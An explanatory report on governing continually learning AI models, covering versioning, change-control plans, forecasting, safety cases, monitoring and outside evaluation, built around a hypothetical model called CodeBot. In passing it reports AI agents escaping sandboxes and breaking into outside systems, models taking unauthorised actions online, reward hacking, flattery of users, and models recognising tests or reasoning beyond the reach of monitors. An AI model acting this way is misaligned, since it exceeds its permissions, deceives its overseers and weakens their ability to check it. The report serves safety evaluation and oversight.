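The simplest rule for identifying versions is that any change to the weights or the tested configuration creates a new one. Users might still see the name "CodeBot" while each answer carries a longer label, such as "codebot-2027-02-14-03", which the developer never reuses. If an answer later turns out to have helped an attacker, investigators can use the label to find out which weights produced it. The Initiative warns that without clear versions it will be harder to tell whether the original training or later learning caused a harm.

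If a medical device must carry an identifier, the FDA requires a new one for each new version. It recommends that the labelling describe the version available to the user, and suggests a version history as one way to inform users of changes. It also asks manufacturers how they will show version information to people reading the device's results, and whether users can decline an update.

An identifier is of little use without a log. For each CodeBot update, the log could record the previous version, the source of the training data, the training method, the quick-test results, and the person or program that approved it. The Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learned in service, so that researchers can trace changes in its behaviour. Such a log may contain private conversations, so outside auditors might see only descriptions of the data.

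METR's template is less demanding. Its Model Reports have a changelog, but this tracks changes to the report rather than to the model, and CodeBot could change hundreds of times between two reports. The August edition also has developers keep records for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. These cover the model's architecture, evaluations, safeguards and the systems that use it, but not its weights, and without the weights nobody can run a new test on an old version.

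Keeping every checkpoint is expensive but possible for a single model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 144 updates a month, CodeBot would add 288 terabytes a month, or about 3.5 petabytes a year. Its developer could reduce this by keeping only the fully tested checkpoints, all checkpoints from the past month and one a week from before then. A larger archive also gives thieves more to steal, and each copy needs the same protection from theft as the model in service.

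The archive allows the developer to restore old weights, but CodeBot would still have the notes it has written and the tools it has acquired. Nobody would have tested January's weights with June's tools. The developer should therefore store the matching prompt, tools and safeguards with each checkpoint, and practise restoring the whole set. Restoring it also brings back the old version's faults, including any security holes that later updates had closed.

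### Prompts, memory and customers' own weights

A version should include everything the developer controls that could change a test result. That means the system prompt, tools, permissions, filters and reasoning settings as well as the weights. A change in instructions altered Grok's behaviour, and a change in the reasoning setting altered Kaplan's results, so both belong in the version. A complete identifier would refer to a list of these parts, each with its own number. Changing a filter would then create a new version of CodeBot without suggesting that the weights had changed.

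Other companies also need this information. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the owner of an AI application often depends on a model that a supplier can change without notice. The owner may then be running a different configuration from the one its safety case covers. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that stores approved safety cases and lets oversight bodies trace changes from one version to the next. Such a registry would work much better if suppliers disclosed an exact identifier for every change.

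Memory is harder to fit into this scheme. If every note that CodeBot made about a user created a new version, the developer would have millions of them. The developer could instead define a version to include the rules for what CodeBot may store, for how long, and who else's conversations can draw on it, but not the contents of each user's memory. Evaluators would then have to test CodeBot with a realistic, well-filled memory, because an agent's own notes can weaken its refusals, as the Qwen experiment showed. Notes that all users share should count as part of the version, since one bad entry could affect everyone.

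Each customer's own weights need a separate identifier. In Chan's example of 500 companies whose models update every minute, saving a full copy of a trillion-weight model at every update would take about 1.4 million terabytes a day. Developers would more likely keep one shared model and give each customer an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model. If an adapter were a thousandth of the model's size, the daily total would fall to about 1,400 terabytes. The identifier would then specify both the shared model and the adapter.

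Storage is an easier problem than testing. Suppose 500 customers each have a variant of CodeBot, and five of the variants have stopped refusing requests for malware. If evaluators test 50 variants at random, they have a 59% chance of missing all five. The developer could run a quick refusal test on every variant and reserve fuller assessments for those whose data or uses suggest more danger. For example, a variant that a security company trained on real attacks deserves more attention than one that a shop trained on stock lists.

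The FDA already distinguishes updates that are the same on every device from updates that adapt to a particular hospital or patient. Manufacturers have to explain which local conditions justify a local change. In the presentation *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, FDA official Paulsen (2024) says the agency may also want to see monitoring across several sites. For CodeBot, this would mean publishing test results for the shared model and the range of results across customers' variants.

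Each test result should list the identifiers it covers, whatever the developer counts as a version. The Initiative also suggests reporting how long an evaluation is likely to remain valid. For example, CodeBot's developer could state in the January system card that the hacking results hold for 30 days or until the score rises by 5 points, whichever comes first. A reader in July would then know that the results had expired.

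### Approving changes in advance

The FDA faced a similar problem with medical AI. Manufacturers normally need a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages them from improving it. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. The law covers all medical devices, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies it to those that use AI. The agency first finalised this guidance in December 2024. It issued another final version in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

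A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes each intended change, including how often it will happen and whether software will make it automatically. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and informing users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.

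Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer follows the protocol for each change. It tests the modified device on data kept separate from training, and compares it with both the original and the last modified version. Using both comparisons protects against a slow decline that a single baseline can miss. If the new version fails criteria the manufacturer set in advance, and the change itself caused the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and does not introduce the change. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan could face seizure of the device or a court order.

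One example is Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA, describes the second version. That version made one planned change, adding a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When this information is missing, the software falls back on the first version.

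The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Under the plan, the new version could be at most 10 percentage points worse at recognising the disease or at ruling it out.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it recognised | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients in whom it ruled the disease out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

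Both intervals stay well above −10, so the second version met the criteria. The results don't establish that it is better, because both intervals include zero. Testing the same patients twice made the comparison more precise, but they were also the patients in the first version's main study. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how the software will perform elsewhere.

Fibresolve's second version is a fixed model that its makers tested before use. The FDA's guidance also covers devices that learn continuously, but Healthcare Dive reported that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device as of November 2024. Paulsen listed questions the FDA would probably consider for such devices, including how specific the planned changes can be and what limits apply to automatic updates. A later review, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial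 resistance monitoring*, states that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of a model.

### Europe's exception for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as medical diagnosis. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

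*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the description needs. "The system will improve as it learns from new patients" would cover nearly any change, but a list of permitted inputs and minimum scores for each patient group would give an assessor something to check. The FDA's plans are the most developed model for such a description.

A proposed reform of the EU's separate law on medical devices would introduce change plans there too. The article *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* welcomes this but warns that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. It also says that under the present rules, the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models stay fixed.

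### Would a change plan work for CodeBot?

Article 43(4) would not apply to CodeBot as a general-purpose model, though it could apply to a high-risk system built on CodeBot. A regulator, or an independent body whose decisions the developer had agreed to follow, could still approve a similar plan for CodeBot. The plan might allow CodeBot to learn from accepted code and new software manuals, but not to gain new tools or permissions. The drift bounds described above could serve as acceptance criteria, and the developer would discard any update that failed them.

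Much of the procedure would carry over well. The developer would have to choose its criteria before seeing the results, and changes outside the plan would need a new review. Recording failures would matter even more than it does for Fibresolve. Suppose an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. A developer that tested 20 such updates would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With a complete record, a reviewer could see how many updates failed before one passed and require stronger evidence.

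The two products differ most in their range of uses. Fibresolve gives one kind of answer about one disease, and doctors can check it against a final diagnosis. The FDA generally requires planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, which prevents many surprises. CodeBot's users can ask it for almost anything, and a change meant to improve one skill may affect another that nobody thought to list. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover the abilities of such models after training instead of specifying them beforehand.

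A more accurate Fibresolve is normally safer, so its plan needs only minimum scores. CodeBot's plan would also need maximum scores, because a version that finds more faults in software is more useful to criminals as well as to programmers. The developer could reach those maximums by improving CodeBot as intended.

Those maximum scores limit how long a plan could last. If evaluators had approved CodeBot up to 70% on the hacking tasks, it would reach that score after 200 updates, or about six weeks. A six-month plan would have to cover about 876 updates, and CodeBot would complete every hacking task well before the end. Advance approval could save a lot of work when a model's dangerous abilities change slowly, but if a model improves as fast as CodeBot, the developer would need a new full assessment almost as soon as it finished the last one.

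## Could continuous assessment replace testing before release?

A plan approved in advance would last CodeBot about six weeks. Its developer could instead test the model once before launch and then keep assessing it for as long as people use it. Researchers and developers have proposed forecasting how learning will change a model, keeping its safety case up to date, and monitoring what it does. Each could replace some repeat tests. The case for dropping the test before launch is much weaker, because assessment during use begins only when the model can already do harm.

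### Forecasting where learning will lead

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study a learning system's trajectory, the path its behaviour takes as it gains experience. A test before release measures one point on that path. Ideally, evaluators would retest the system after each step of learning, but the researchers consider this infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns often and differently for each user.

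Their argument also covers systems whose weights stay fixed. A chatbot adapts within a conversation to what the user has typed, and adapts across conversations if it keeps notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its state z, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. For an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution:

p(output | z, x)

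A frozen system with no memory doesn't change with experience, so a test result for a given input holds for every user on every day. If CodeBot changes with experience, two people can ask it the same question and in effect get answers from two different systems.

The state is too large to evaluate directly. Evaluators would instead measure a behavioural profile, made up of what the system can do and what it tends to do. For CodeBot, this might include its hacking score and its refusal rate. Before release, they would map the profiles it could reach, using a sandbox (an isolated environment that imitates real use):

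1. Start many copies of CodeBot from the same checkpoint.
2. Give each copy a different stream of experience. Evaluators write some of the streams themselves, including deliberate attacks. Simulated programmers who react to CodeBot's answers supply others, and some copies choose their own next task.
3. Let each copy learn from feedback just as it would in service, through its weights, its notes or both.
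4. Switch off learning at regular intervals and measure each copy's profile.
5. Record which profiles the copies reach, and how often.

If 12 of 300 copies stopped refusing requests for malware within a month, and all 12 had worked mainly for security researchers, the developer would know which customers' copies to watch most closely.

Evaluators can also use the sandbox records to train a predictive monitor. At each pause, they know the copy's earlier state, its experience since then, and its new profile. The monitor can learn from many such examples to predict a copy's new profile from its earlier state and experience. After release, it might estimate a 30% chance that one customer's CodeBot will fall below a 90% refusal rate within a week, and the developer could stop that copy from learning, whereas drift bounds take effect only after a model has drifted.

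There is still little evidence for this. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own and cite one working example, in which Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window. Forecasting CodeBot's refusals over months of weight updates would be far harder.

The sandbox would also be expensive. At one update every five hours, each copy would need 876 updates to simulate six months of use, and 300 copies would need about 263,000. Cursor trained Composer on billions of tokens from real users, and simulated users would have to generate as many for each copy. A developer would probably shorten the runs or train on less data, and the copies might then learn differently from the deployed model.

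### Two ways for a forecast to fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that might defeat their own proposal. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists understand the equations of the weather well but can't forecast it far ahead, because they can't measure its present state precisely enough. If learning systems behave in this way, the error in a forecast grows roughly as follows:

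error after t updates = starting error × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the number of updates it takes for the error to double. As an invented example, suppose evaluators know CodeBot's profile to within 0.1 points, the error doubles every ten updates, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 5 points. The forecast is then useful for 56 updates, or about 12 days. Measuring the starting profile ten times as precisely would extend this only to 90 updates, or about 19 days. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible in learning systems but do not estimate how quickly errors grow.

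The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it settles into from some starting points and never reaches from others. CodeBot might have one in which it stays careful and another in which it gives in to anyone who insists. Every copy in the sandbox could settle into the careful pattern while some customers' copies settle into the other.

Running more copies helps only slowly. If 300 independent copies all stay safe, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such copies would become unsafe. Among 500 customers with their own versions of CodeBot, that still allows for nearly five unsafe ones. The calculation also holds only if the simulated experience resembles real experience. The 1% limit doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker would search for the rare inputs that lead to the bad pattern.

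A sandbox is better at giving a developer reasons to hold a model back than at proving that the model is safe to release, because one bad run is enough to show a danger that any number of good runs could miss.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest building systems that are easier to forecast. Developers could choose learning rules that bring slightly different copies closer together. They could limit how much experience a copy accumulates, so that it stays within the range where forecasts are reliable. They could also add a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable.

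Critics may doubt that any general-purpose learner can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle the question, and that evaluators could start now with chatbots that have memories. This is a good reason to do the research, but developers would need the results before they could rely on forecasts instead of tests. The researchers also concede that developers could ignore their advice, and they leave regulation to later work.

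### A safety case with live evidence

A safety case can cover a single decision to release a model or the whole time the model is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a topic that still needed research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the release. In industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. They trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its design, not only because it passed a test.

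OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation before a training run can continue, which is a step towards continuous assessment. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

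Lee and colleagues offer a safety case pattern for systems that keep changing. Its main claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." The developer supports this claim with a formal procedure for changes, a way to undo them, a comparison with the earlier version, and safety performance indicators, which are live measurements that must stay within limits the developer set in advance. CodeBot's safety case might include the following, with invented limits.

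| Claim | Live indicator | Limit | If CodeBot crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot carry out advanced cyberattacks | Score on hacking tasks | At most 55% | Stop the updates and begin a full assessment |
| It refuses requests for malware | Refusal rate on fresh prompts | At least 95% | Restore an earlier version that passes |
| The classifier stops most requests that CodeBot fails to refuse | Share of planted attacks it catches | At least 90% | Restrict access until the classifier is fixed |
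| Staff respond quickly to misuse | Time from a planted attack to a human response | At most one hour | Limit high-risk uses until response times recover |

The developer has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Otherwise, people may continue to use a model whose safety case has failed while the developer discusses what to do. The developer also has to trace which other claims depend on the failed one. For example, if the model refuses fewer attacks, more of them reach the classifier.

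Some safety claims can't be usefully monitored while a model is in use. A developer can't wait for successful biological attacks to find out whether its model helps novices carry them out, and a study with human participants takes far longer than updating the model. The safety case would have to set an expiry date for the study's results and require a new study before then.

Lee and colleagues require only that a new version show no statistically significant decline from the prior one, so their comparison needs the same firm baseline and burden of proof as a re-evaluation trigger.

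Lee and colleagues don't try the pattern in their own case study either, which examines a system that helps score bids for government contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, decisions were inconsistent 2.8% of the time when an AI model replaced one of the two human reviewers, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The study compared two fixed processes, so it doesn't show whether a safety case can keep up with a system that changes.

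Even a well-designed safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues warn of this risk for safety cases in general. A dashboard of live indicators could do the same if nobody has the authority to suspend the service when an indicator fails.

### Monitoring behaviour and internal activity

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal agents. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, which inspect a model's internal activity. Above them are a model that reviews what the agent has done, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and human staff. OpenAI tests the system on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has testers try to defeat it. Recorded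 incidents can be replayed at any time, so CodeBot's developer could repeat that part of the testing after every update.

In August, OpenAI described monitors for Astra that read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff to review and interrupt risky activity. These monitors cover training, evaluation and use by staff, so they can catch a problem long before release.

Monitoring helps only if it is running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring, which the company was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the break-in. This is a good argument for continuous monitoring, though it relies on OpenAI's own estimate.

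A more lasting limit is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models may do more of their problem-solving without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has therefore prioritized monitoring their internal activity directly.

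One of the team's methods translates that activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with h, a list of numbers that records a model's activity at one point. One program, V, turns the numbers into a written description, V(h). Another, R, tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two programs together to reduce:

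reconstruction error = distance between h and R(V(h))

A description that leaves out important information makes the numbers harder to reconstruct, so training favours informative descriptions. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its text never mentioned one. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. This matters for continuous assessment because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

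However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Monitors may also become less reliable if the model keeps learning. V and R start as copies of the model they interpret and are trained on its activity, so, like OpenAI's activation classifiers, they may misinterpret it after an update. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly point out that text-reading monitors set up on the released checkpoint may later raise false alarms or miss new kinds of failure. CodeBot's developer would therefore have to keep testing its monitors as well as the model.

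Monitoring real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how reasoning models can search conversations for subtle signs that an answer did not help the user, even when the user hasn't noticed. Like the user reactions in Cursor's live training, these signs should reveal misuse less readily than they reveal faults that harm users.

The main reason to test before release is that monitoring records what people do with a model, not everything it could do. If CodeBot has learned to plan a devastating cyberattack but nobody has asked it to, its logs will look normal. Evaluators can discover the ability by asking CodeBot to plan such an attack in a controlled setting. OpenAI does not present monitoring as a substitute for this work. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulations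 of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns safeguards to each stage, starting with sandboxes during research.

### When the tests themselves cause trouble

A model that never stops learning could learn from its assessments. The simplest precaution is to test a copy of the current checkpoint with learning switched off, and keep the results out of the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandbox includes such pauses in learning. This precaution prevents CodeBot from learning directly from a test, but users might later discuss the questions with it, or it might learn to recognise the style of the test. Evaluators would still need fresh questions, and methods that read internal activity might help them notice when the model has recognised a test.

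Continuous testing also gives a model more chances to escape from a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was evaluating the models without cyber safeguards, and an outside supplier's misconfigured environment gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online.

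Trajectory evaluation could be riskier still, because evaluators would deliberately steer some copies towards dangerous behaviour and run them for long periods. They would need stronger containment than for a short test, and would have to prove before the first run that it works.

### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

An alarm limits damage only from the moment somebody acts on it. A rough estimate of what happens before then is:

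harmful answers before the fix = harmful answers per day × days to detect and fix the problem

Suppose CodeBot gives a million answers a day, and a bad update makes one in every 100,000 useful for a serious attack, or ten a day. If detection takes six hours and the rollback takes two more, about three of these answers will reach users. OpenAI needed several days to detect and undo the update that made GPT-4o's answers too flattering.

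Three harmful answers might be tolerable if the result is spam, but one could be catastrophic if it helps someone release a dangerous pathogen. The developer could give each update to 1% of users first, which would cut the expected number of harmful answers in those eight hours to about 0.03. But at that rate, a harmful answer would occur only about once every ten days, so the trial would probably end before there was one for the monitor to detect. Small trials usually reveal common faults, such as flattery, but often miss rare, severe ones.

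A better reply is that some monitors can prevent the harm, such as a classifier that blocks an answer while CodeBot is still writing it. The developer would still have to test the classifier before relying on it, so part of the testing before release would move from the model to its safeguards.

None of these measures works on weights that the developer no longer controls. If the developer publishes CodeBot's January weights, anyone can download them, remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring. Before an open release, evaluators therefore have to consider everything that people could plausibly do with the weights afterwards. If thieves take the weights, the developer can't restore their copy to an earlier version, so it needs to know roughly how dangerous each stored checkpoint is and protect it accordingly, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

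### Standing access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator who tests one checkpoint before launch is finished after submitting a report. To check a continuous assessment, the evaluator would need repeated access to new checkpoints, live indicators, alarms and the records of how staff responded.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives an idea of how much work it can take to assess a single incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board. METR used AI to read the material and spent roughly $400,000 on it. It had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. Even then, METR was unsure whether it could trust the AI's account of what other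 AI agents had done.

Permanent evaluators would face this problem every day. They could hide known incidents in the records and count how many their AI tools find. They would also need guaranteed computing power, because a company that can limit it can slow down an investigation and so has some control over the result.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measurements. These evaluators would be much better placed to assess a changing model than a team that visits before each release.

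There are two good objections to standing access. Giving more people access to sensitive systems creates more ways for secrets to leak, and evaluators who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it. The company could reduce the first risk by letting evaluators work only on its own secure computers. To reduce the second, evaluators need a contract that protects their right to report problems, and it helps to have several evaluation organisations that are independent of each other. CodeBot's evaluators should also be able to choose a checkpoint without warning and test it themselves, so the developer can't prepare a particularly safe version for them.

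The public needs continuing information too. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders can learn about a problem this way without waiting for the next system card, but the process is voluntary and OpenAI runs it.

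### Are frozen models any safer?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, dispute the assumption that a fixed system is the safe choice. Writing about reinforcement learning systems in general, they list several ways the world changes after deployment: a system's own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people change its goals, and situations arise that training did not cover. They argue that a system that can't learn then gets worse or has to wait for people to retrain it, and that both carry safety risks. They conclude that fixed systems are "not a viably safer alternative".

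A simulated pendulum illustrates this. A program has to push it upright while rust builds up in the joint. One version of the program kept learning for 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy every 30,000 steps and ran it without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the fixed copies eventually did as well as the version that kept learning. On the rusting one, they got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough. The same trend appeared across 30 runs, though the researchers note that better tuning might narrow the gap.

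Commercial systems have also benefited from learning while in use. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool separate from Composer, handles over 400 million requests a day and has used update cycles of one and a half to two hours. Learning from users led it to make 21% fewer suggestions, while the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

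These results concern how well a system does its job. A fixed pendulum controller fails by letting the rod fall, whereas safety frameworks mainly address the risk that a model becomes too good at something dangerous or too willing to help with it. Changes in the world do not make a frozen CodeBot better at hacking.

CodeBot can still become less safe if researchers discover a security hole in a library it recommends, or if attackers find a new way past its refusals. The argument is right about such cases, but the developer can respond without continuously updating the weights. It can give CodeBot the latest security notices, update the classifier, or train and test a new version. Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of adaptation, but they object that people usually decide when it happens. For a model with dangerous abilities, though, that decision is an important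 safeguard.

They also limit their claim to systems that receive a trustworthy reward signal, and they count users' acceptance rate for suggestions as reliable feedback. That rate may be a reasonable measure of whether suggestions were useful, but it is not a reliable measure of safety, as Composer's reward hacking and GPT-4o's flattery showed. Nobody could tell from ordinary users' signals whether CodeBot had become more helpful to terrorists.

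Behdin and colleagues are closer to their critics on testing than their conclusion suggests. They advise developers to keep validating a system during use and to have a fallback ready. Lyft compared the effects of matching methods by alternating between them in live service before adopting the new one everywhere. Behdin and colleagues also recommend treating checkpoints as evolving rather than as separate versions, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a fallback, since a developer can only fall back to a version it has saved and identified. Their argument gives good reasons to assess frozen models after release too, but not to release a learning model without testing it first.

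### Which tests could a developer drop?

The table gives a judgement for each of the main duties before release.

| Duty | Could continuous assessment replace it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First full test of dangerous abilities | No | Monitoring may not reveal an ability until somebody uses it |
| Full test after a modest update | Sometimes, up to a time limit | Quick tests and proven forecasts could justify a longer interval |
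| Tests of refusals and classifiers after an update | Yes, if they run before users get the update | A developer can automate many of them |
| First approval of safeguards | No | The safeguards have to work from the first day |
| Renewed approval of safeguards | Largely, while the live indicators stay within their limits | The evidence is more recent than a periodic review |
| Assessment before granting new tools or publishing weights | No | The first use may do lasting harm, and nobody can recall published weights |
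| System card | Yes, after the first edition | A record that the developer keeps current is more accurate than a fixed document |

Tests of safeguards are the most promising candidates for continuous assessment, because automated methods are already strong. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to search for ways around its classifiers for biological weapons. The company wanted the system to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, and declared this goal complete on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. A developer could run a system like this on every checkpoint. The result applies to one kind of safeguard, and doesn't show that automation can replace a study of whether novices could build a weapon with the model's help.

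Full tests after modest updates are harder to replace, because the developer would be relying on forecasts that nobody has yet shown to work over long periods. CodeBot's developer could check the forecasts by running both methods side by side. Before each full assessment, the predictive monitor would give a range meant to contain the new hacking score 90% of the time. If about 18 of the first 20 results fell within their ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, the developer would have some evidence for testing less often. At one assessment every six months, collecting 20 results would take ten years, so the developer would first have to test more often than it does now.
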